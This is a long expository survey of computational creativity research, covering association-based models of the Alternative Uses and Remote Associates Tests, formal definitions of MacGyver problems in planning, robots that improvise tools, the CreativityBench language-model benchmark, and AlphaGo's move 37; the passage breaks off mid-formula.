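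OROC finds new uses in much the same way. It takes the affordances of similar objects and assigns them to the original object. Dental floss resembles string in shape and material, for example, so OROC infers that someone could sew with it. This lets the program take the Alternative Uses Test, which asks people for as many uses as they can think of for an object such as a brick. Psychologists use the test to measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to an open question.

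The method works best for uses that depend on the properties of the unaltered object. One person suggested smashing a cup to use its sharp edges. An unbroken cup has little in common with a blade, so a search for similar objects would probably miss this use. Relying on similarity can also lead to poor substitutes, such as a newspaper for an umbrella.

Human judges rated OROC's answers on the measures that psychologists apply to people's answers, and Olteţeanu compared the results with human performance. She also examined which properties made judges rate an answer highly. The ratings show whether the answers are sensible or original, but not how OROC found them, since a program that picked uses from a list written by a person could also earn high ratings. Olteţeanu therefore also compared OROC with what people said when they thought aloud during the test. This is better evidence about process,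 though thinking aloud may change how people search.

### comRAT-C and the Remote Associates Test

Mednick devised the Remote Associates Test to measure people's ability to make associations. People are given three words and have to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese", as in cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake. Researchers often use a set of 144 such problems for which Bowden and Jung-Beeman published human results in 2003, including how many people solved each problem and how quickly.

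*comRAT-C* (2015) introduced Olteţeanu's program for solving them. The program gets its knowledge from the most frequent pairs of adjacent words in a large collection of American English. When it reads "cake flour", it stores each word as a concept if it hasn't already, and adds a link between them labelled with the number of times the pair occurs. Each word gradually acquires links to all the words it has appeared next to.

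Given three cue words, comRAT-C activates every word linked to any of them. *Computationally resurrecting the functional Remote Associates Test using cognitive word associates* (Olteţeanu, Schöttner and Schuberth, 2018) traces the example above. "Chocolate" is linked to "swiss" and "cake", but "cheese" is linked to all three cues, so the program answers "cheese". If no word is linked to all three, it can offer one linked to two.

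Several words may connect to all three cues, so the program also needs a way to rank them. Olteţeanu, Schultheis and Dyer (2017), in *Computationally constructing a repository of compound remote associates test items*, give the formula. The probability of an answer a, given a cue q, is the frequency of that pair divided by the total frequency of all the pairs that contain the cue:

P(a | q) = f(q, a) / Σₖ f(q, wₖ)

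The score for the answer is the average over the three cues:

P(a) = [P(a | q₁) + P(a | q₂) + P(a | q₃)] / 3

In the data for that paper, pairs containing "bone" occur 4,048 times, 159 of them with "health", which gives a probability of 0.0393. The probability is 0.0145 for "animal" and 0.0035 for "brain". The score is the average of the three, so "health" scores about 0.019 as the answer to all three cues. Averaging means that one strong link can make up for two weak ones. An answer with probabilities of 0.30, 0.01 and 0.01 would score higher than one with 0.10 for every cue, although the second fits the cues more evenly.

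According to Bower and colleagues, comRAT-C solved 64 of the 144 problems, or 44 per cent, and for more than 20 others it gave plausible answers that were not on the official list. People solved an average of about 33 when they had seven seconds for each problem and 44 when they had 15. The program's probabilities correlated with how hard people found the problems, at between 0.3 and 0.52, depending on the time limit and on whether difficulty was measured by the share of people who succeeded or by how long they took.

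Olteţeanu, Gautam and Falomir (2015) made a pilot version of the test with pictures instead of words, gave it to people and adapted the program to solve it. They called the adapted program comRAT-V.

### Does comRAT-C solve the problems as people do?

The correlation is evidence that comRAT-C has something in common with human solvers, but even at 0.52 it accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in difficulty. It could also arise without any similarity in process. If people find a problem easier when its cues often occur next to the answer, any program using the same frequencies would tend to rank the problems in a similar order. The original paper aimed only to find out whether convergence could solve the problems and whether frequency might affect how people solve them. The thesis goes further and calls the framework successful in modelling creative problem solving across a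 wide variety of tasks.

Frequency affects people's answers. In *The Road Not Taken*, Gupta, Jang and colleagues (2012) gave 132 students 48 problems. The wrong answers of students who did badly tended to be common words, meaning words that many other words bring to mind. Only 2 per cent solved the hardest problem, "jury", "door" and "side". The answer is "panel", but "room" comes to mind more easily.

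Gupta and colleagues also compared two models. The first looked for the word closest in meaning to the average of the three cues. On average, it ranked the correct answer above 99.5 per cent of the other words, but it explained only 2 per cent of the variation in how often people found the answers. The second added a bias towards common words and explained 21 per cent. A program can therefore do well on the test even if the problems it gets wrong are not the ones people find hard. Gupta and colleagues warn that even an impressive fit to human data is not evidence for a model unless one compares the model with alternatives.

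However, word frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. comRAT-C's formula measures how often a cue occurs with the answer compared with the cue's other partners, not how common the answer is. Olteţeanu and colleagues report a later experiment that varied frequency and probability separately and found that both affected people's accuracy and speed. *Influence of Semantic Distance and Psycholinguistic Characteristics on Remote Associates Test Performance*, a 2026 conference paper on the same 144 problems, found that people did better when the words were closer in meaning. The effects of word frequency were less consistent and depended on the time limit.

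*Modeling the Remote Associates Test as Retrievals from Semantic Memory* (Schatz, Jones and Laird, 2022) presents the strongest rival to comRAT-C. Its model retrieves one word at a time, starting with the one that the cues activate most strongly, and stops if it hasn't found an answer after a set number of attempts. For "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", it first retrieves "snow", which has no link to "cake". It rejects "snow", blocks it from being retrieved again and then retrieves "cheese". comRAT-C gives the same answer but considers all the candidates together.

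The best version of this model accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in difficulty when people had seven seconds and 98 per cent when they had 15. This is a much better fit than comRAT-C's, but the comparison is not strictly fair, because Schatz and colleagues chose the number of attempts that best matched the human results. The best version used associations collected from people, even though that database contained all the necessary links for only 51 of the 144 problems, while a database of word pairs from Google Books contained them for all 144.

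Schatz and colleagues also found that problems with more forward links were easier for people, with a correlation of 0.87. The link from "stomach" to "acid" runs forwards, as in "stomach acid", while the link from "rain" to "acid" runs backwards through "acid rain". comRAT-C's links have no direction, so it cannot represent this difference. Schatz and colleagues also could not recreate comRAT-C's database from the published instructions, which makes the model's results harder to check.

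Changing the test is another way to compare the program with people. In *The Impact of Adding a Fourth Item*, Diaz, Nelson and colleagues (2023) added a fourth cue to the usual three in experiments with 551 adults. Accuracy improved overall, mainly on hard problems, but on easy ones the extra cue made no difference or lowered accuracy. In a search like comRAT-C's, another cue linked to the right answer should usually help, because it rules out candidate answers that lack that link. Diaz and colleagues conclude that people rely on both automatic association and deliberate strategies, depending on the problem. Some of the pattern may be a statistical effect, because the study used the same three-cue scores to classify problems as easy or hard and as the baseline for measuring improvement.

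The order of the cues also affects how well people do. When Bower and colleagues showed the cues one at a time, students solved 38 per cent of the problems that began with the most familiar cue and 30 per cent of those that began with the least familiar. comRAT-C activates all three cues together and averages their probabilities, so their order makes no difference.

Olteţeanu's later studies support her account of what makes the problems work, but they do not settle how people solve them. For the 2017 paper, she and her colleagues ran the method in reverse to generate about 17 million new problems, and gave 113 people a random 50 of these along with 50 from the established set. On average, people solved 26.2 of the new problems and 26.4 of the old ones, and those who did well on one set tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.54). In 2018 Olteţeanu and colleagues used people's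 associations instead of word pairs to generate problems such as "daisy", "tulip" and "vase", with the answer "flower". The program's probabilities again correlated with how well people did, which suggests that association strength matters beyond common phrases. However, Schatz's model also depends on association strength, so these results do not favour comRAT-C's way of searching over retrieving one word at a time.

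### CreaCogs and Wiggins' framework

In Wiggins' terms, comRAT-C and Schatz's model search for much the same thing, a word that goes with all three cues, but use different techniques (T). His framework can describe this difference, but it doesn't predict which problems a person will find hard. To predict that, a theory has to specify how memory is organised and what the solver retrieves first. CreaCogs specifies both, at least for some tasks, so tests could show that it is wrong.

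CreaCogs also offers an explanation for some cases of uninspiration. The solution to the matchstick puzzle was within the rules, which allowed changes to the equals sign. Someone who only moves the matches in the numerals has a T that cannot reach this solution, which Wiggins would call generative uninspiration. CreaCogs attributes this to the solver's templates for equations, in which the numbers can change but the signs are fixed. Seeing the signs as movable matches is a T-transformation, since the rules of the puzzle stay the same.

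Wiggins' framework covers much that CreaCogs leaves out, including composers without a set problem, listeners who judge music by different rules (E in his notation) and communities that change the rules of a style. CreaCogs deals with the knowledge of one solver, who needs a goal, such as hanging up a pendulum. That goal also determines whether an answer is good.

Chen and Ye criticise Olteţeanu's book for saying little about how a creative system could learn for itself. OROC can propose sewing with dental floss, for example, but a person who tried it might find that it works well on canvas and badly on silk, and would remember this next time. Wiggins's framework can at least describe such learning, as a change in T, although he too doesn't say how a program should do it.

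## MacGyver problems: goals an agent cannot reach with what it knows

In Duncker's problem, someone who thinks of the pendulum only as the thing to hang cannot get the nail into the ceiling, however long they consider the uses they already have in mind. Some robotics researchers call puzzles like this MacGyver problems, after the secret agent in a 1980s American television series who got out of trouble with everyday objects such as paper clips and rubber bands. Sarathy and Scheutz (2017) formally defined these problems in *The MacGyver Test*. They wanted a practical test of a machine's resourcefulness as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

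Sarathy and Scheutz open with the example of a suit covered in lint in a house with no lint remover. A resourceful person winds some duct tape back onto its roll with the sticky side out and rolls it over the suit. Sarathy and Scheutz borrow some definitions from automated planning to state exactly what a robot would have to discover before it could do this.

### Classical planning

A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In classical planning it relies on a planning domain with three components, Σ = (S, A, γ):

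- S is the set of states. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, such as "the block is at L2".
- A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
- γ is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes a particular action in a particular state.

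This is much like a Markov decision process, except that the outcome of every action is certain and the agent has a goal instead of rewards.

A planning problem, (Σ, s₀, g), adds an initial state s₀ and a goal g, which is a set of facts. A plan π is any sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if every fact in g holds in the state where the plan ends:

g ⊆ γ(s₀, π)

Γ̂(s₀) is the set of states that the agent can reach from s₀ by any sequence of actions. If none of these states contains g, the planner reports failure. It cannot add an action that is missing from its list.

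### From the universe to an insight

Sarathy and Scheutz compare what an agent knows with what it could do. Their universe, 𝕌, is a planning domain that covers everything any agent could perceive or do. Unlike Wiggins' universe of concepts, it contains physical states and actions.

The world, 𝕎, is the part of the universe that one species of agent can perceive and act on with its sensors and moving parts. A robot without a temperature sensor, for example, has no hot or cold objects in its world.

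The agent subdomain, Σᵢ, is the part of that world that a particular agent is aware of at time i. For example, a robot arm might be able to push a block along a table even though its program contains no action for pushing. Pushing is then in the arm's world but not in its subdomain.

A MacGyver problem, (𝕎, s₀, g), is one whose goal the agent could reach in its world but cannot reach in its current subdomain:

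g ⊆ s for some s in Γ̂_𝕎(s₀), but for no s in Γ̂_Σ(s₀)

The paper's own formula differs slightly, requiring the goal to hold in every state that is reachable in the world but not in the subdomain. This would rule out almost any realistic problem, since most of those states are unrelated to the goal, but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.

To solve the problem, the agent has to change its subdomain. Such a domain modification can be an extension or a contraction, though Sarathy and Scheutz work out only extensions. An extension, Σⱼ⁺, contains states, actions or transitions from the agent's world that were missing from its subdomain, and the agent adds them to what it already had:

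Σⱼ = Σᵢ ∪ Σⱼ⁺

An agent might find extensions to what it knows by observing its surroundings, examining itself or taking advice. Many of these extensions would be changes of T in Wiggins' terms, because they alter what the agent can reach and not what the rules permit.

A strategy, ω = (π, Δ), combines a plan π with a set of domain modifications Δ. It is an insightful strategy if it includes at least one modification and leaves the agent able to reach the goal with what it then knows. Sarathy and Scheutz compare the point at which the goal becomes reachable, after which only ordinary planning remains, to the moment of insight in people. They also suggest a stricter version, in which the agent must be able to find the plan in polynomial time, meaning roughly that the search stays manageable as problems grow. The stricter version seems closer to human insight, because a person can know every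 relevant fact about a puzzle and still not see the answer.

### The block and the towel

Sarathy and Scheutz illustrate the definitions with a robot arm, a towel and a block. There are three locations, with the towel at L1, the block at L2 and nothing at L3. At the start the arm is not near, touching or holding anything. It has five actions, where o stands for either object and l for a location:

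| Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| reach(o, l) | o is at l | The arm is near l |
| grasp(o, l) | The arm is near l and o is at l | The arm is touching o |
| lift(o, l) | The arm is touching o and o is at l | The arm is holding o, o is no longer at l, and the arm is no longer near l |
| carryTo(o, l) | The arm is holding o | o is at l, and the arm is no longer holding it |
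| release(o, l) | The arm is touching o and o is at l | The arm is no longer touching o |

Moving the block to L3 is easy. The arm reaches for the block, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to L3 and releases it.

Now suppose the arm must move the block to L3 without touching it. This is impossible with these actions. Only carryTo puts an object in a new place, and the arm must already be holding the object to use it. The arm can only come to hold an object through lift, which requires the arm to be touching that object. Every plan that moves the block therefore includes a state in which the arm touches it.

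Sarathy and Scheutz do not mention here that a goal in classical planning describes only the final state. The easy plan also ends with the block at L3 and the arm not touching it, so the goal does not rule it out. Expressing the ban would require removing the action of grasping the block, or adding a fact that records whether the arm has ever touched it.

The arm lacks the fact covered(o₁, o₂), which holds when one object lies over another, and the action push(o, l₁, l₂), which slides an object along the surface. It can already carry the towel to L2, and if it does, it may observe that the towel now covers the block. If it also discovers pushing, it can slide the towel and the block together to L3 without touching the block.

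The definitions specify what the arm has to discover, but not how to discover it. The arm's world also contains many facts that don't help, such as the towel's colour or the noise the block makes when tapped. The other example comes closer to a method. An agent has to tighten a screw but has no screwdriver. It has pliers, a hammer, a coin, a mug, a towel and some duct tape, and its actions include gripping a fastener with a tool. If it relaxes this action to gripping any object with a tool, it can consider holding the coin in the pliers and turning the screw with that, even if the screw is in a hole too deep to reach with the coin alone.

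### How hard it is to recognise a MacGyver problem

Sarathy and Scheutz prove two theorems about deciding whether a given problem is a MacGyver problem. The first is that a program can always decide this. The agent's world and subdomain both have a finite number of states, so a brute-force search will eventually establish whether the goal is reachable in the world but not in the subdomain.

The second theorem is that the task is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the input. No program can solve every case quickly. The difficulty comes from the number of states. Fifty independent facts, each true or false, already give about 10¹⁵ states.

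The first half of the proof shows that the task is in EXPSPACE, because it consists of deciding whether a plan exists for the subdomain and whether one exists for the world, and both problems are in EXPSPACE.

The second half has to show that the task is at least as hard as any other in the class. Sarathy and Scheutz take an arbitrary planning problem and build a new world by adding one state that satisfies the goal, plus actions that lead to it from every other state. The agent keeps the original domain as its subdomain. They then assert that the original problem has a plan exactly when the new problem is a MacGyver problem.

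This is the wrong way round. In the new world the goal is always one action away, so the new problem is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original problem has no plan, meaning that the agent cannot reach the goal with its original domain. If the original task is to move the block to L3, the arm already has a plan, so the problem is not a MacGyver problem.

The theorem is still correct despite the mistake. The construction shows that recognising MacGyver problems is at least as hard as recognising planning problems with no plan. That is as hard as recognising problems with a plan, because a program that decides whether a plan exists can also decide whether none exists by swapping its yes and no answers, which takes no extra memory. In technical terms, EXPSPACE is closed under complement. Recognising MacGyver problems is therefore EXPSPACE-complete.

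The theorem concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are easy. It also assumes that whoever is deciding has a full description of the agent's world, which the agent lacks. An agent may be able to establish that it cannot reach the goal with what it knows, but not whether it is missing an idea or the goal is impossible.

Sarathy and Scheutz also propose a measure of difficulty, the M-number, which is the length of the shortest program that lists the best insightful strategies. No program can calculate this length in general, and anyone trying to calculate it would first have to know the best strategies. The M-number also seems to be a poor measure of difficulty, since a strategy like "hold the coin in the pliers" is very short but may take a long time to find.

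### The light switch

Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, widened the idea to cover agents that learn by trial and error as well as agents that plan. They use "concept" for any state or action. An agent starts with a set of known concepts, C, which is only part of the set Č of all the concepts it could know. If C is not enough to reach the goal, creative problem solving is the process by which the agent manipulates C to discover new concepts that make the goal reachable:

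C′ = f(C), where C′ ⊄ C

Gizzi and colleagues call C the agent's conceptual space, but it contains what one agent knows rather than what the accepted rules of a domain allow.

One example is a robot in a three-by-three grid of squares, with a box in front of the exit. The robot can move to another square and can push the box onto an empty one. Leaving the room takes only ordinary planning, because the robot can push the box aside and go out. The task becomes a MacGyver problem if the robot must leave with the lights off, and the lights stay off only while something presses down a switch on the floor. The robot knows of no action that presses the switch, so it can succeed only if it discovers that it can also push the box onto the switch.

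A solution to such a problem is valuable because it works, and new to the agent because the agent previously lacked the concepts for it. Gizzi and colleagues therefore regard any successful solution as creative. In Boden's terms it is P-creative, even if thousands of people have weighed down a switch with a box before. Gizzi and colleagues' definition also has an advantage over Sarathy and Scheutz's from 2017, which counts advice as a way of extending the subdomain. Under the 2017 definition, a robot that someone had told to put the box on the switch would have an insightful strategy without having discovered anything.

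Whether the robot is creative still depends on what its programmer left out. If the programmer had allowed it to push the box onto any square, instead of any empty square, an ordinary planner would have found the same solution. Whether a person is creative also depends on what they already knew, since repeating a trick they have seen deserves little credit. But a person's ignorance is usually genuine, whereas a programmer can create a robot's by deleting a line from a list.

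### Three ways to extend what an agent knows

Gizzi and colleagues classify the ways of getting from C to C′ using Boden's three names:

- In exploratory methods, the agent searches Č under the guidance of a score. The robot might push the box around until a reward signals that the lights have gone off.
- In combinational methods, it joins concepts it already has, c′ = f(c₁, …, cₖ). The robot might treat the box and the switch as a single object, a switch with a box on it.
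- In transformational methods, it redescribes all its known concepts in other terms, c′ = f(c). The robot might describe its actions by the forces they apply, and find that a box on the switch exerts a downward force.

"Exploration" and "transformation" have slightly different meanings here than in Boden's work. Exploration takes the agent beyond what it knows, and transformation is a change of description that need not break any rule.

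The exploratory category could also include almost any program that learns by trial and error. Gizzi and colleagues avoid this by requiring the result to be novel. A program that discovers that Tupperware can hold food does not qualify, but one that uses it as a soap dish does. They acknowledge that they applied this test subjectively.

### Robots that improvise

An exploratory system comes from Xie, Ebert and colleagues (2019), in *Improvisation through Physical Understanding*, who trained a robot arm to use unfamiliar objects as tools. The user clicks on an object in the camera image, such as a piece of rubbish, and on the place where it should go. The program then samples 100 sequences of arm movements and uses a neural network to predict the video that each would produce. It gives each sequence a cost, the expected distance between the object's position d_t and its target d_g, added up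 over time:

c = Σ_t E[‖d_t − d_g‖]

The program keeps the cheapest sequences, samples new ones similar to them, and after three rounds carries out the best.

The network learned from about 22,800 recordings of robots moving without human guidance and 1,200 demonstrations in which people guided the arm by hand through tasks with 20 different tools. Xie and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks with tools from the training and ten with new ones. It left objects less than half as far from their targets as methods that either imitated the demonstrations or planned without them. When no ordinary tool was available, the arm swept the rubbish aside with a water bottle. It also pushed a single object directly when a tool would not have helped.

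The demonstrations had already shown the arm how to pick up a tool and sweep with it. The robot found new objects to use in this familiar technique, mostly for sweeping, wiping and hooking, but it did not discover tool use itself.

Nair, Shrivatsav and Chernova (2020), in *Tool Macgyvering*, took the combinational route with a robot that builds a tool from two objects. It has ten objects in front of it and one of six actions to perform, such as hitting, scooping or turning a screw. This gives about 100 possible constructions for each task. The robot scores every one for shape, material and whether the parts will attach to each other, and adds the three scores together:

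Φ = φ_shape + φ_material + φ_attachment

The robot gets the objects' shapes from a camera and infers their materials using a handheld spectrometer, which measures how a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. It can join objects by pushing one into something soft, gripping one with pliers or tongs, or using magnets. It builds and tests the construction with the best score, and if that construction fails, it tries the next one on the list.

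In each of 60 test cases, human assessors judged only one pair of objects correct, and the method found it in 58 (96.67 per cent). Two earlier versions found it in only 27 and 60 per cent of cases, mostly because they ignored materials and proposed objects such as foam hammers. The robot usually ranked another pair first, though, with the correct one about sixth on average and in the top five in 67 per cent of cases. One successful construction was a screwdriver made from a coin and pliers, which Sarathy and Scheutz had described as a thought experiment.

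Here too, people supplied much of the solution. Nair and colleagues specified which materials suit each action, assumed that every tool has a handle and a working part, and programmed the movements for using the tool in advance. The robot worked out which two objects could serve as the handle and the working part.

As an example of transformation, Gizzi and colleagues describe a robot by Murooka, Okada and Inaba that tightens screws on its own body. The program redescribes the robot's movements in terms of the force, momentum and friction involved in turning a screw. With this description, the robot could repair itself, attach hooks to its body and carry shopping bags on them. Gizzi and colleagues report a demonstration but no success rate, so the evidence is weaker than for the other two robots. It is also doubtful that the robot transformed anything itself, since engineers chose the new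 description. Gizzi and colleagues accept that it is hard to find a description that makes the solution evident.

### CreativityBench

Language models have read about a very wide range of objects, so nobody has to list the properties of a coin or a water bottle for them. The MacGyver dataset of 2024 was an early test of whether they can use this knowledge in unusual ways. It is a collection of everyday problems, described in words and designed to work against functional fixedness. One problem is to remove debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaking goggles and some long tongs.

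*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on 100 of these problems: a plain request for a solution, and a prompt that took the model through the available tools, their parts and their physical properties. The detailed prompt slightly raised the average feasibility rating of GPT-4.1-mini's solutions, from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, but did not make them more creative. Another language model gave these ratings, and Qian and colleagues wanted a test whose scoring depended less on a model's opinion.

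CreativityBench, released in May 2026, starts from a database of affordances, the actions that objects make possible. GPT-5.2 divided 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts, described each part's physical properties and current state, and listed 157,427 actions that the parts make possible. Each entry includes any preparation the object needs and what the action requires of the surroundings and the thing acted on. For example, glass can cut only after someone breaks it, and only if the other material is softer. A part's uses also depend on its state. An empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion.

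The researchers then worked backwards from answers to questions:

1. They picked an affordance from the database, such as cutting with the sharp part of a key, with a balance of common and rare ones.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a situation that called for this action, without mentioning it.
3. A language model checked whether another part of the same object would do the job better, and if so they chose a different affordance.
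4. They added 3, 6, 9 or 12 other objects, leaving out any that the model judged to offer a better solution.

This produced about 14,000 tasks. The model under test reads the situation and a description of every object and part, then chooses an object and a part and explains how to use them. It gets full credit only if both choices match the stored answer.

| Model | Right object | Right object and part |
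|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2% | 11.9% |
| Average | 51.5% | 19.1% |

These scores are well above chance. If the four numbers of extra objects are equally common, a random guess would pick the right object about 14 per cent of the time, and both the right object and the right part about 2 per cent of the time. But even when the models chose the right object, they chose the right part only 37 per cent of the time.

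GPT-5.2 had written the tasks but scored 18 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Larger models in the same family did better, but with diminishing returns. Qwen3's score rose by six percentage points between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but by only one more between 14 billion and 32 billion. All the models did worse when the answer was a rare use of an object.

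Qian and colleagues tried other ways of running the test on a tenth of the tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 14.0 per cent with a prompt that required step-by-step reasoning about properties and affordances, and 14.2 per cent without it. They conclude that such prompts bring only marginal gains. That is fair for most of the models but not for Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, whose scores rose by three to four percentage points, a relative increase of nearly a fifth.

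Making the models request each object's description separately had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 fell to 8.3 per cent and Qwen3-32B fell from 24.9 to 7.0 per cent, so Qwen3-32B lost its lead. Most of the models looked at only a few objects before answering, and when they got both the object and the part wrong, they had often never looked at the right object.

### Is there only one right answer?

CreativityBench scores models against a stored answer, although MacGyver problems often have several good solutions. If the stored answer is to cut some tape with a key and a model suggests the edge of a tin lid, the model scores nothing, even if the lid would work. Language models both generated and checked the stored answers, so a mistake or a quirk of taste could easily pass through both stages. The criteria for preferring an answer also included how typical or common it was, which is poorly suited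 to a test of creativity.

Qian and colleagues offer some evidence against the objection. They had another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compare the wrong answers with the stored ones, and it chose the stored answer more than 95 per cent of the time. When they asked what was wrong with the other answers, it mostly listed physical errors, such as choosing an object of the wrong shape or assuming a feature the object lacked. However, the model's input for the comparison included the reasons for preferring the stored answer, and the question about errors assumed that the other answers were worse.

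The same judge rated how feasible each proposed action was, regardless of whether it matched the stored answer. GPT-5.2's solutions averaged 4.39 out of 5 when it chose the right object and part, and 4.30 when it got both wrong. GPT-5 Mini's wrong solutions scored higher than its right ones, at 4.46 against 4.26. Qwen3-32B's average fell from 3.23 to 2.69. On this evidence, many of GPT-5.2's wrong answers may be workable alternatives, while Qwen3-32B's are more often real mistakes. The gap between 18 and 26 per cent is therefore a much less secure basis for ranking the two models than it seems. However, the judge is a language model and may have given GPT-5.2 credit for plausible explanations of actions that would not work.

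Ten people with scientific or technical backgrounds also attempted 100 of the tasks. They chose the right object in 45.0 per cent of cases and the right object and part in 14.6 per cent, which is worse than most of the models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of reading long descriptions of so many parts, which is surely part of the reason. But low scores would also be expected if many tasks had more than one good answer. When the participants saw the stored answers, they rated the case for preferring them at 3.58 out of 5 on average, which is favourable but doesn't suggest that the other answers were plainly wrong.

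The scores therefore measure how often a model picks the answer the test's makers consider best, and do not show that GPT-5.2 fails to solve 82 per cent of such problems. Choosing the wrong part of the right object looks more like a real weakness, since GPT-5.2's feasibility rating fell to 3.72 in those cases. A better check would be for people to try a sample of the wrong answers with real objects, or at least judge them without knowing which answer was stored.

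### Pictures, and training for the test

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the test with pictures, called MM-CreativityBench. Each of its 333 tasks begins with a generated image of a scene. Before answering, the model can request a closer view of an object and then of one of its parts. The best model without extra training, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the right object and part in 24.0 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 19.2 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.2 on the earlier test, although the tasks are not directly comparable. AI companies have since released newer models than those tested in either paper, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current models.

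Two patterns from the text tasks did not hold when the tasks used pictures. In the text tasks, models did better when the other objects had similar affordances to the right one, and Qian and colleagues suggested that the similar objects worked as a hint. With pictures, similar objects made the tasks harder. Common uses were also easier than rare ones in the text tasks, but not in the picture tasks. The picture test is much smaller and differs from the text test in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Still, the results suggest that the earlier explanations don't apply generally to how models solve these problems.

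The follow-up also tested a two-stage training method. First, a model learned to imitate good examples of inspecting objects and their parts before answering. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same situation. The better reply relied on what the picture showed, while the worse one was fluent but misleading, for example because it described a part as having a property it lacked.

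| Model | Before training | Imitation only | Preferences only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15.6% | 20.4% | 24.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.2% | 27.3% | 26.1% | 39.3% |

The percentages are for choosing both the right object and the right part. The two stages together more than doubled both models' scores, and the smaller model finished slightly ahead of the larger one. Most of the improvement came from choosing parts. When the smaller model had the right object, it picked the right part about 40 per cent of the time before training and about 72 per cent afterwards. It also needed an average of 6.2 steps instead of 18.9.

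The training and test tasks shared no scenes, objects or parts, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But both sets of tasks came from the same affordance database, and the training examples relied on its entries about which parts suit which purposes. The models may have become better at reasoning about physical objects, or they may have learned what sort of answer matches the database. Testing them on problems from another source, such as the MacGyver dataset, would help to distinguish these explanations.

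## Move 37: AlphaGo's unexpected move against Lee Sedol

It is hard to know whether CreativityBench's rejected answers would work unless someone tries them. An unexpected move in the board game Go is easier to judge, because every game ends in a win or a loss. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's research company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. People remember the match mostly for move 37 of the second game, a move by AlphaGo that professionals at first thought was a mistake.

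### The second game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones stay in place unless the opponent surrounds and captures them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, so players pay close attention to how many lines a stone is from the edge. A stone on the third line secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth gives up some of that territory for influence over the centre. According to the web page *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, the fifth line is conventionally considered too high for territory and too low for influence.

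AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth, a move called a shoulder hit. Players often use a shoulder hit to press a third-line stone towards the edge, but against a fourth-line stone it offers the opponent a wider strip of territory. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a commentator checking his screens for an error before saying he thought it was an original move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*).

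Move 37 made more sense alongside AlphaGo's earlier moves. Kierulf (2016) points out in *AlphaGo Don't Care* that AlphaGo had skipped a standard extension along the bottom at move 13, and at move 15 had made a small threat that players usually save for much later. Moves 29 and 37 tied these stones together, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory there.

Accounts differ on how much the move mattered. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But his match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), quotes the professional Yoo Changhyuk, who blamed the loss on Lee's mistakes late in the game, when Lee had only a minute for each move. Either explanation could be right, because Lee was a few points behind when he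 resigned (British Go Association, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!*, 2016).

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) provides better evidence that the move was good. It uses KataGo, a later program that plays far better than any human, to analyse the game. KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

### How AlphaGo chose it

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search. It covers the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played Lee was newer but worked in the same general way.

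The first component, the policy network, learned to predict human moves by training on 30 million positions played on an online Go server. Given a new position, it assigns a probability to every legal move. In tests, the move it rated most likely matched the human player's 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network to win games against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games, and DeepMind used it to produce another 30 million positions, each from a different game. The second component, the value network, learned from these positions to estimate who would win from a given position.

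The search still took its suggested moves from the original network, which had learned from human games. AlphaGo played better that way, and Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. Much of AlphaGo's judgement about who was winning, however, came from games it had played against itself.

Tree search combines the two by running a large number of simulations, each in four steps:

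1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The policy network gives each legal move there a probability.
3. The value network estimates the result, and a much faster, cruder program plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. The program uses this figure to update the average result of every move that led there.

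The score in step 1 is

score = q + c · p · √m / (1 + n)

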